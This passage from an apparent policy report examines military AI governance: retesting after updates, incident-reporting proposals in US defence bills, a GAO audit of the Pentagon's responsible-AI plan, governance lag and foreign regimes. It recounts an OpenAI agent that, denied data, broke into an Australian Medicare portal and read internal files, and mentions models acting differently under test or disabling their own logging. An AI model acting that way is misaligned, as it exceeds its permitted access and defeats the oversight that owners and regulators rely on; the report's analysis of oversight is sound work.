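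Engineers need to rehearse a rollback before anyone depends on it. The old version may not read the new map format, or the supplier may no longer offer it. Rolling back may also reopen a security flaw that the update had closed. If no earlier version is safe, people have to do the system's work themselves, and operators who haven't searched video unaided for a year may be slow at it. *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), the defence bill that the Senate committee reported in June, includes a section on assessing how AI affects warfighters' ability to retain their skills.

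### Retesting after changes

A new version of the model is the obvious reason to test a system again. Other reasons are easier to miss, such as a different camera, a reworded standing instruction to a language model, an extra tool for an agent, a new theatre of war, or a change in the enemy's camouflage.

Testers need not repeat every test in the retest. They can run the old and new versions on the same withheld cases and look at where the results differ. Suppose the old version of the hypothetical program missed 50 of 1,000 vehicles and the new one misses 40. The overall miss rate has fallen, but 25 of those 40 might be vehicles that the old version found, perhaps all of one type. Operators who had learned to trust the program with that type would now be worse off.

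Under the U.S. Senate bill by Coons and Reed, the Pentagon's operational test office would ensure that changes to an approved system go through suitable tests, to show that they haven't degraded critical safety features. Each approval would expire after three years. A model that changes monthly could go through 36 versions in that time, so the expiry date would be only a backstop to those tests. The bill would also treat a "substantially similar variant" of an approved system as approved, but it doesn't define the phrase, so a supplier could describe almost any update that way.

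In May 2026 a House subcommittee drafted its own provisions for the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. They cover targeting aids as well as weapons, and changes to software, models, data and operational context may count as material. But the draft calls for procedures for "rapidly fielding" systems after such changes, which emphasizes getting them back into use. It also calls for periodic re-evaluation, and for reports to Congress twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems the Pentagon has approved, restricted or suspended. A separate section would create a registry of version history and performance for models on shared platforms, which would make it easier to return to an earlier version.

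### The Medicare portal breach

A unit that monitors an AI system learns from what goes wrong, but other units learn only if someone reports it, and reports can take months. For example, by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

One case has an unusually full public record. In June, OpenAI gave an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, the task of researching medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to make the server carry out its instructions. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it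 had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the following sequence from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
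| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of it | 92 |

Most of the delay came before OpenAI had documented the breach, which it found by looking back over what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A reporting deadline can't shorten that stage, because nobody can report a breach they haven't noticed, but live monitoring can, as it did in the UK AI Security Institute's July tests.

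OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell the Australians. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company wanted to finish its investigation first and later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. If OpenAI had had to report within 72 hours of discovery, the Australians would have been told in mid-August.

The last nine days of the delay occurred within the government. OpenAI had sent its warning to an inbox for public tips, which staff checked once a day, and the warning then moved slowly up through the agency. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

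The case shows how a warning can get lost between a developer and a government. It is a civilian case, and the agent was still in training and evaluation, so the case can't show how often fielded military systems fail. But armed forces buy from the same companies, and each of their contracts could name a contact who is on duty at all hours.

### What an incident system needs

Decades of incident reporting in aviation and nuclear power suggest what military AI would need. An incident system should first define an incident broadly enough to include near misses. A near miss between two aircraft reveals much the same fault as a collision, and near misses are far more common. They matter most for systems such as the interceptor, whose real uses are too few to provide much data.

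The duty to report needs a deadline. Under long-standing US nuclear rules, plant operators must notify the regulator within one, four or eight hours of certain events, depending on the type, and follow up with a written report within 60 days. Two deadlines let an operator report quickly first and fully later, whereas OpenAI thought it had to choose between a fast report and a complete one.

People also have to be able to report their own mistakes safely. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US civil aviation. NASA can't punish pilots, and it removes names from the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although accidents and crimes don't qualify. Because pilots choose whether to report, a doubling of reports may mean that failures have doubled or that pilots have become more willing to admit them. An armed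 force would therefore need random checks as well as reports to estimate a failure rate.

The investigator should be independent of the programme, because a programme manager who investigates his own targeting software has an interest in blaming the operator. In US civil aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but doesn't certify aircraft or write the rules, so it can criticise the regulator without criticising its own work.

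Finally, each serious case needs a classified report and a public one. The US Air Force does something similar after major crashes. It holds a safety investigation, in which it can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a separate accident investigation, whose report it can release.

These approaches won't transfer perfectly to military AI. Airlines fly many copies of the same aircraft and have no enemy searching their incident reports for weaknesses. An AI model may also change before an investigator finishes examining the old version.

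### The House and Senate proposals

The House subcommittee's draft proposes a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, written for the law firm Wiley Rein, Brown calls it the first of its kind. The draft tells the Pentagon to borrow from "established safety incident reporting programs" but doesn't name any.

Its definition is broad. An incident occurs when an AI system:

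- causes unintended harm to operations, safety or security
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits
- materially degrades performance in real or realistic conditions
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm

An agent that broke into another network would meet the second condition even if it did no damage. Exploitable weaknesses count as vulnerabilities before anyone has exploited them, and staff would have to report those too.

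A designated official would sort the reports into those that need a response across the department, within one programme or locally. For the first group, the Pentagon would have to write a plan and confirm that the fixes were in place before using the system further. This requirement is the strongest part of the House Armed Services Committee draft, but it covers only reports that the official puts in the first group, so it might never apply to a dangerous targeting aid that only one unit uses.

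Other parts of the draft are weaker. It requires "prompt" reporting but sets no deadline, and the designated official doesn't have to be independent of the programmes. Troops, civilian staff and contractors who report in good faith would be protected from retaliation "on the basis of that report alone", so a manager who could point to a second reason might still punish them.

The programme would cover AI systems "within the Department of Defense", so it might miss a failure in a supplier's laboratory. The U.S. Senate defence bill would partly fill that gap. It would have the Pentagon require reports from AI contractors with at least $100 million in contracts, if they or their model's developer had spent $1 billion on AI research in three years. But those reports would concern risks from the contractors' security practices, so they may not cover a model's misbehaviour during training.

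The Senate committee also proposed an incident repository, which the Arms Control Association describes as tracking data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Those categories overlap heavily with the House definition. The main difference, on this description, is that the House programme would also require someone to act on the information. The bill by Coons and Reed had no repository, so the committee must have added it. The House procedure could supply the Senate's repository with data.

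### What secrecy costs

Secrecy can prevent units from discovering that they share a problem. Suppose ten units use the hypothetical program 200 times each, and its true failure rate has doubled to 2%. If each unit keeps its own count and restricts the program at six failures, about two of the ten will restrict it and the other eight will keep using it as before. If they pool their 2,000 uses and set the limit at 31 failures, the false-alarm rate falls slightly, to about 1.4%, and they catch the problem about 94% of the time, so all ten can act on it.

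Secrecy also keeps people outside the armed forces from learning about incidents. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists the Medicare breach as incident 1707, and any developer or agency can read about it there. A similar failure in a classified system would not be listed, and an ally using the same model might repeat it.

Some details should stay secret. If a certain camouflage net hides tanks from the program, publishing that fact would tell the enemy which net to use. But the general lesson is often safe to share. A notice could warn, without naming the program or the class of vehicle, that an update improved detection on average but worsened it for one class, and advise others to check each class separately.

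Inspectors with security clearances can provide some of the scrutiny that comes from publicity elsewhere. They can read logs, question operators, compare programmes and check whether promised fixes have been made. They need the power to do this without the programme's permission. The House draft includes a mechanism for timely access to logs, system data and model information, but it doesn't provide for outside inspectors.

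Legislators can also help. Under the House draft, the defence committees would receive an annual report from 2027 to 2031 on the number of incidents, the main trends and the corrective action. The report would be unclassified but could have a classified annex. In Australia, lawmakers questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, on 6 October, and the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the breach (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026). At a senator's request, the government then released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which confirmed the nine-day delay inside government. A committee could demand the same kind of evidence about a classified incident in a closed session.

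A legislative committee can't ask about an incident it has never heard of, so its oversight depends on the duty to report. Inspectors and legislators with clearances are better placed to hold officials to account than to spread lessons, because they can't share what they learn with engineers who lack clearances. They could share more lessons if the law required a version of each finding that those engineers are allowed to read.

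## Keeping the rules up with the technology

An incident report protects other units only after someone has turned its lesson into a rule and the units follow it. Governance lag is the delay between a change in what AI can do, or what people use it for, and a working rule that deals with the change. The lag has four parts: the time it takes for someone to notice the change, for officials to write a rule, for an agency to find people to run it, and for programmes to apply it to real systems. A remedy for one of these delays often does not shorten the others.

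### Noticing, writing, staffing and applying

Offices notice changes late when they lack information. Officials in the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO) said that the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026. They thought the real total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Inventories, incident reports and tests of new models help more than faster drafting, which can't produce a rule for a use that nobody has reported. CDAO's policy staff also use "sandboxes", in which several agencies compare real uses of AI with existing policy to find gaps.

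Rules take longer to write when many offices have to agree on them. The DoD Inspector General found that two documents defining CDAO's role were still drafts in June 2024, about two years after the office replaced the Pentagon's earlier AI centre. But an official with enough authority can issue rules quickly. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed guidance on AI-assisted software development on 31 August 2026, and it took effect eight days later (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Setting deadlines and requiring fewer signatures can shorten delays.

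A finished rule needs people who can explain it, check compliance and grant exceptions. GAO reported in 2023 that the Pentagon had not made anyone responsible for finishing the definition of its AI workforce and had no timeline for doing so. GAO's recommendations were still open in September 2025, and one was not expected to be completed until March 2027. Shortening the staffing delay will require money, posts and permission to fill them.

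Programmes also take time to comply with new rules, because they already have contracts, test plans and half-written code. If a new rule requires agents to log every command and a programme's contract doesn't mention logs, the programme has to negotiate the change, pay for it and test it. Standard contract wording and ready-made tools would help, as would an official who refuses to approve systems that don't comply.

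The longest delay usually deserves the most attention. If an agency takes 4 months to notice a change, 6 to write a rule, 8 to staff it and 12 to apply it, the lag is 30 months. A deadline that halves the drafting time would cut the lag to 27 months, while halving the time to apply the rule would cut it to 24. Starting to hire when drafting begins would also cut it to 24.

To measure the lag, an agency would record when the change happened and when each affected programme complied. It would also have to count the programmes that have not yet complied, or the lag would look too short. If six of ten programmes comply after 4 months and the other four still have not complied after 24, the average for the six is 4 months, but the average for all ten will be at least 12.

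### The responsible-AI plan and the reorganised AI office

The Pentagon's effort to apply its 2020 ethical principles has faced all of these delays. A memo in May 2021 set out six "tenets" covering governance, warfighters' trust, development and purchasing, requirements, work with partners, and the workforce. The plan for carrying them out came in June 2022, 28 months after the principles. It assigned 64 tasks, called lines of effort, to offices across the department. CDAO provides the guidance, but the armed services and defence agencies must find their own staff and resources for most of the work.

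In August 2025 the department had CDAO report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary of defense. The move may bring policy staff closer to the engineers, which could help them notice changes sooner. It also adds a layer of management between them and the officials who can settle a dispute between two services.

The January 2026 strategy then changed what the department means by responsible AI. According to GAO, it clarified that responsible AI means using models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. This definition concerns contract terms and has little connection to the monitoring and verification in the 2021 tenets. A programme described as following "responsible AI" could now be following either version.

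### GAO's audit of October 2026

GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon between 12 June and 14 August 2025 and asked each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. GAO updated its case summaries to March 2026. GAO cautions that ten chosen cases can't show how common any problem is across the department.

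Every one of the ten had taken at least one step towards governing its project. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps to establish oversight activities. The answers about the projects themselves were less reassuring:

- Four respondents said that no requirements for their project matched the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after fielding.
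- Six said that their offices had identified risks in operational use, and four said that theirs had not.

The four offices that had found no risks are not necessarily the safest, since an office that hadn't looked for risks would also report none. Some projects were at an early stage, as Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). This may explain some of the uncertainty about monitoring.

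Two respondents described obstacles that better-written policy would not remove. The Marine Corps could not get the responsible-AI tools in its classified environment. The Air Force found that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics.

EconoTimes and Bot Mutiny both report that CDAO's records listed 29 of the 2022 plan's 64 tasks as unfinished in April 2026. They also report that the department's Responsible AI Working Council, where staff from different services discuss shared problems, did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. NPR confirms that CDAO's responsible-AI division had permission from 2023 to hire ten people and had three in February 2026. GAO obtained all of these figures for its audit from CDAO's own records and officials, who had no obvious reason to make the office look worse than it was.

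CDAO officials attributed the gap in meetings to competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. The gap included April 2025, when agencies had to start following the minimum practices in the 2024 framework. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during those months. The Joint Staff, which was not among the ten in the survey, had trouble coordinating work on the 2022 plan. The Air Force was building its own governance structure and had trouble obtaining other components' practices.

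GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter setting out its roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule, and that it address the division's staffing needs. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026. The Pentagon agreed with both new recommendations by email but had implemented neither by 22 October, only eight days after the audit came out. The staffing recommendation is in doubt because CDAO officials had already told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring.

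### Why finished tasks don't measure safety

By April 2026 the Pentagon had finished 35 of the 64 tasks, or about 55%. The percentage weights all tasks equally, so having each component name or hire a responsible-AI lead, one of the first tasks completed, counts as much as developing a test that reveals hidden failures. The department could also raise the percentage by dropping the hardest tasks.

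The Pentagon's list also dates from June 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, so the department could complete all 64 tasks and still lack suitable rules for agents. Completing a task doesn't oblige any programme to use the result either. Czyz told NPR that the department has signalled people should follow the memo containing the tenets, but that it is "not a department instruction".

Measures based on systems would be more informative than a list of finished tasks. The Pentagon could count how many fielded systems have test results for the version now in use, and how long programmes take to retest after a change. It could also compare the serious failures that random checks find with those that units report. These numbers are harder to collect, and some would have to stay secret, but they would show whether the plan had changed anything in the field.

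### NSPM-11's eleven deadlines

In NSPM-11 the White House set deadlines for eleven tasks. Four were due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and seven within 120 days, by 3 October.

| Task | Due | What the public can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Update the weapons directive | 3 September | The 2023 text was still the latest public version in early December; possibly late, possibly secret |
| Policy on governing AI in national security systems | 3 September | Not public by early December; possibly late, possibly secret |
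| Classified annex | 3 September | Secret by design |
| Roadmap for computing resources, including a test range | 3 September | No duty to publish |
| Purchasing that brings in models from several suppliers quickly | 3 October | No duty to publish |
| Partnerships with companies to protect their models | 3 October | No duty to publish |
| Exchanges for sharing data and models between agencies | 3 October | Agencies only had to start them; no duty to publish |
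| Reserve of AI experts from outside government | 3 October | Officials only had to "initiate efforts"; no duty to publish |
| Training curriculum on AI | 3 October | Officials had to put it into use; no duty to publish |
| Joint strategy for AI risk, with baseline security practices | 3 October | White House officials review it before publication |
| Standard test methods | 3 October | White House officials review them; publication only "where appropriate" |

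As with the testing deadlines, the lack of a public document doesn't prove that anyone was late. The government could remove most of the doubt by publishing only the date each task was completed.

Some of the deadlines would be easy to meet without achieving much. Officials had to "develop and implement" the curriculum, but they only had to initiate "efforts to establish" a reserve of experts, and a single planning meeting might count as that. The memorandum's eleven deadlines mostly speed up the writing of rules. Agencies must bring their own policies into line after the new guidance appears, but the memorandum sets no date for this or for systems already in use to comply.

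### Comparing the clocks

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes one of the best-known measures of how quickly the technology changes. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks. If *m* is the number of months between two dates and the rate holds, task length grows between them by a factor of:

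2^(*m* ÷ 3.6)

| Interval | Growth in task length |
|---|---|
| 30 days, the Pentagon's target for deploying new models | 1.2-fold |
| 90 days, NSPM-11's shorter deadline | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months, the time between annual reviews | 10-fold |
| 14 months, from the end of GAO's survey to its report | 15-fold |
| 36 months, the life of an approval under the Coons-Reed bill | about 1,000-fold |

The last row shows that three years is a very long time to leave an approval unexamined if anything like the present rate continues. It is not a forecast, since it would mean models that complete tasks of about 27,000 hours, more than 13 years of full-time work for one person.

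METR's estimate covers mostly software tasks, and a tenfold rise in task length doesn't make a model ten times better at military work. A soldier's task may involve an enemy who lies, colleagues who disagree and results that nobody can check for weeks. Some military systems hardly follow this trend. The hypothetical vehicle-marking program won't find more tanks when another company's model gets better at writing code, and its performance could fall as soon as the enemy uses new camouflage nets.

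The pace of change matters most for rules about agents. Suppose a rule allows an agent to work alone until it has finished a task, after which an officer checks the result. If the longest tasks the agent can handle would take a person an hour, the officer has up to an hour's worth of work to check. A year later, at METR's rate, it could be ten hours' worth, with many more chances for an early mistake to affect everything after it. The same rule would then protect much less. A rule requiring a check before each irreversible step would remain effective for longer.

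### Annual reviews, expiry dates and triggers

Annual reviews are simple, and staff can plan for them. NSPM-11 requires one for the weapons directive and for agencies' own AI policies. Pentagon guidance from March 2024 had already set up a yearly check on whether the department's AI strategy needed revising, according to GAO. If changes arrive evenly through the year, each waits six months on average for the next review. Quarterly reviews would cut the wait to about six weeks but take four times as many meetings. An annual review is therefore better suited to stable matters, such as who may approve a weapon, than to the list of tools an agent may use.

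Expiry dates force a decision, because something changes if officials do nothing. They are safer on permissions, such as the one-year waivers in the 2024 framework, than on protections. A unit whose approval expires has to stop using the system or justify keeping it, whereas an expired safeguard leaves the system in use without that protection. Putting expiry dates on permissions still carries risks. An air-defence system shouldn't switch off in the middle of a war because a form is late, so a short extension should be available if a named official signs it.

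Renewals also take work. If each of the 378 reported uses needed a new approval every year, officials would have to process about three every two working days. At that rate, they would probably start renewing approvals without reviewing them. It would make more sense to give short expiry dates to approvals for agents and targeting aids, and longer ones to approvals for software that predicts when a lorry needs new tyres.

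A trigger starts a review when something specific happens, whatever the date. A capability trigger, for example, might require new controls once a model can complete a certain cyber task in tests. This keeps pace with the technology, provided someone runs the tests. But METR finds these capabilities increasingly hard to measure, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Officials would therefore be wise to set the trigger somewhat below the level of capability that worries them.

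A use trigger is easier to check when software can detect it. A system can record that a new unit has logged in, that someone has connected an agent to another network, or that its output now goes into strike planning. It can't detect the new use if the casualty officers in the earlier example look at the same screen and draw a different conclusion, so agencies will still need inspectors who ask people how they use the tools.

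### Broad rules with technical annexes

A rule that names a technology goes out of date quickly, so rules can last longer if they state a result instead, such as "an operator must be able to stop an agent before it takes an irreversible step". A technical annex can set out which steps count as irreversible, how much warning the operator needs and how testers check that the rule is met. Specialists could revise the annex within days of a new tool appearing, without changing the main rule.

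Without the annex, programmes will interpret a broad rule differently. One might count sending an email as irreversible, while another counts only deleting data. Both could report full compliance, and an inspector would have trouble proving either wrong. The weapons directive already has this problem. Just Security opens its analysis of the directive by complaining that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, although the Pentagon has had a written definition for years.

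The NSPM-11 memorandum similarly names four broad properties, including reliability, and leaves the detail to separate test methods and security practices.

A technical office can also use an annex to weaken a rule quietly. If it lowers a pass mark in the annex from 90% to 80%, the rule itself looks as strict as before. One solution would be to let the office tighten a standard alone but require a senior official's signature to loosen it. Over time this could leave programmes with old requirements that are no longer useful, so the annual review should look for rules to delete as well as add.

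### The cost of changing rules often

A shorter lag is not always better, because programmes must spend time and money on every change. If an agency revises a rule every three months and a programme needs four months to comply, the agency will replace each version before the programme can meet it. Contractors may then charge more for the uncertainty, or wait to see whether the next version makes the work unnecessary. Frequent changes also make it hard to learn whether a rule works, as with the short-lived 2024 framework.

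Agencies could collect routine rule changes and issue them on one or two fixed dates a year, with time to comply. Urgent changes would need a separate route. For example, if a unit discovers that an agent can turn off its own logging, the agency should restrict that agent before the next scheduled update. An urgent restriction could take effect at once and end after, say, 90 days unless officials adopt it in the normal way. This is an exception to the advice against letting protections expire, and it is defensible only if officials must record a decision before the restriction ends.

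### Reserve staff and the steering committee

All of these remedies need people to carry them out. In NSPM-11, the White House told agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists. It also ordered work to begin on the AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of outside experts who would help the government when needed. A reserve could be very useful for a few weeks after a serious incident or the release of a surprising model. Its members would need security clearances in advance, because the emergency might be over before new clearances were granted. Many would probably work for AI companies, so agencies would have to keep them out of decisions about their employers' products.

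A reserve of outside experts is a poor substitute for permanent staff, because someone has to know why a rule exists, which programmes have exceptions and what went wrong last time. CDAO's responsible-AI division also had seven vacancies it already had permission to fill, and more outside experts won't help much if the department doesn't want to fill the posts it has.

In section 1535 of the 2026 defence act, Congress also required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must forecast the development of AI that could lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It must also propose policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that now exist, and report to Congress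 by 31 January 2027.

The committee could shorten the first delay by forecasting changes. Its leaders also have the rank to order a rule, unlike the working-level council. But they are very busy, and a forecast has no effect on a programme until someone acts on it. Each forecast would be more useful if it named an observable sign, such as an agent completing a week of staff work without help, and the office that must respond when the sign appears. The committee's legal mandate ends on 31 December 2027, so those offices would have to keep watching for the signs after that.

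## Comparing other states' regimes and agreeing limits with them

A government can update its own rules as the technology changes, but it does not control how strictly rivals test their weapons. Most governments also publish much less about their military AI than the United States does. The table compares five regimes.

| | United States | United Kingdom | NATO | EU AI Act | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
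| Scope | Separate rules for weapons and other AI | One directive for all defence AI | Principles for members' military AI | Excludes purely military and national security AI | Detailed civilian rules; few public military ones |
| Who accepts the risk | Three senior officials for most autonomous weapons; others elsewhere | Named commanders, for risk to life | Each member | Each state, for excluded uses | Not public |
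| Testing duties | Detailed manuals; pass marks vary | Requirements throughout a system's life | A principle of reliability | None for excluded uses | A general rule for all equipment |
| Human control | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Context-appropriate" human involvement | Human responsibility and a means of switching off | None for excluded uses | Weapons under human control, with no public procedure |
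| Outside scrutiny | Congress, GAO, courts | Parliament, an advisory panel, courts | Mostly through members | National parliaments and courts | No independent body known |

### The United Kingdom

The main British rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. They cover robotic and autonomous systems as well as purely digital ones, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Implementing dependable AI in Defence*. A British team building the hypothetical vehicle-marking program would therefore follow the same directive whether or not the program was connected to a weapon. In the United States, connecting the program to a weapon would bring it under Directive 3000.09.

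Together, JSP 936 and the ministry's older safety and legal rules give a project six main tasks:

1. Apply five principles, which AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* lists as human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.
2. Assess the ethical risks. The second part of JSP 936 is a toolkit for this.
3. Meet requirements for quality, safety and security, and collect evidence for assurance.
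4. Answer to a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees compliance. Each major defence organisation has appointed one, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*.
5. Write a safety case, the British forerunner of the assurance case, and have a commander accept any remaining risk to life.
6. Get a legal review of any new weapon.

The fifth task was shaped largely by an accident in 2006, when a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise that missed the danger. The ministry then made named commanders, called duty holders, personally accountable for risks to life. This makes responsibility clearer than a committee's approval does, but duty holders mainly protect service personnel and the public from accidents. The commander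 who orders a strike remains responsible for the risk to civilians.

The UK Parliament provides some outside scrutiny. A House of Lords committee urged caution over AI in weapons in 2023, and ministers replied in *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024). They said at the time that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, but they declined to adopt an official definition. Without a definition, Parliament would struggle to show that they had gone back on this.

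The ministry also publishes minutes of its ethics advisory panel, whose members discussed how the process for urgent purchases might have to change for AI (*MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes*, 2024). But *Supporting Resources*, a page for a military ethics project, confirms that the toolkit for assessing ethical risk is not public, so outsiders can read the principles but cannot see how project teams score their own work against them. Cockburn and Farrow also found practical difficulties in implementing the directive (*AI Assurance in UK Defence*, 2026).

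### NATO and the European Union

NATO's defence ministers adopted six principles of responsible use of AI in October 2021: lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; and bias mitigation. "Governability" includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are a political commitment, and each member applies them through its own law and test offices.

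Suppose an American drone running the hypothetical program passes its marks to a Dutch artillery unit. To know how many vehicles the program misses in snow, the Dutch officer needs American test results for the version in use and in those conditions. Both governments have endorsed reliability as a principle, but that doesn't give the officer those results. NATO could help its members more by agreeing how to share them than by adding a seventh principle.

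The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does not apply to AI supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even if a private company does the work. Because the exemption covers only AI used exclusively for these purposes, the Act would apply if a police force later used the hypothetical program to follow private cars. A product sold for both civilian and military purposes must also comply, though an army using it for defence does not have to.

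National law partly covers the excluded uses. All EU members belong to the 1977 treaty that obliges states to review whether new weapons are lawful, but the treaty doesn't prescribe a procedure or require states to publish the results. Members' constitutions and human rights law limit surveillance. Some states have also issued advice. In 2021, for example, France's defence ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partly autonomous ones under human command.

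The EU also influences weapons development through funding. Its European Defence Fund can't pay to develop lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without the possibility of meaningful human control over selecting and engaging targets. A member state may still build such a weapon with its own money.

### China

Chinese official texts on civilian AI often refer to "risk prevention and control", which means finding dangers early and keeping the technology safe, reliable and controllable. A national standards committee's updated AI safety framework of September 2025 lists loss of human control as a risk. Binding rules on generative AI have been in force since August 2023, but they cover only services offered to the public, so they do not apply to a model that an army uses internally.

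China is preparing more civilian AI law. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (ifeng, 2026). The same month the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (LessWrong, 2026). The essay is good evidence that the party's leadership permits open discussion of the danger, but it doesn't bind any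 military unit.

China set out its main positions on military AI earlier. In a position paper of December 2021, its government called on states to keep weapons under human control, manage military AI by tier and category, and avoid using immature technology. A 2022 working paper then described the autonomous weapons that China considers unacceptable. They are lethal, act without human control throughout their task, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to count, as the text suggests, almost no weapon would qualify. For example, a drone that hunted people by itself for two days would not count as unacceptable if it could be switched off.

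Much less is known about what China does in practice. According to state media, a regulation in force since February 2022 requires all military equipment to go through performance tests, operational tests and assessment in service. The Pentagon uses a similar sequence. China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09 or the Pentagon's test manual for AI, though it may have secret ones. Foreign governments can't tell from the public record whether Chinese testers try a model on inputs altered to cause errors, or whether anyone outside the programme can refuse to field it.

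### Risks that no state can control alone

That ignorance matters because part of the risk comes from the other side's software. Suppose two rivals each have a warning program with a 1% chance per year of a false alarm serious enough to start a crisis. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one such alarm is:

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 2.0%

If one state cuts its rate to 0.1%, the combined rate falls only to about 1.1%. Nearly all the remaining risk then comes from the rival's program, which the first state can neither test nor repair.

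On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Its satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and did not pass it on as a real attack. The fault could have led to the deaths of millions of Americans, but no American safety office could have found it.

Automated forces can also interact dangerously, as when two border-warning programs each respond to the other's alerts. Either side could pause for human review, but a commander may refuse to do so alone, fearing that the enemy will strike during the pause.

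A similar fear can lead armies to field systems early. Each side might prefer that both finish testing, but neither wants to be the only one that waits. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn described governments at the February 2026 summit on military AI as caught in this "prisoner's dilemma". A promise to wait helps only if each side has some reason to believe the other is keeping it.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

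The main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties add protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. They decide by consensus, so any one party can block a proposal, and they adopted their latest protocol in 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

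A group of government experts adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report contains elements of a possible agreement: a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on accountability. A draft from the previous December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, which is close to the US definition.

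Last-minute changes removed much of what a test engineer would want. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text dropped references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The group blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Two of the deleted ideas, reliability and traceability, are among the Pentagon's own 2020 principles. France noted other gaps, including the technical details of testing and legal reviews for modified systems.

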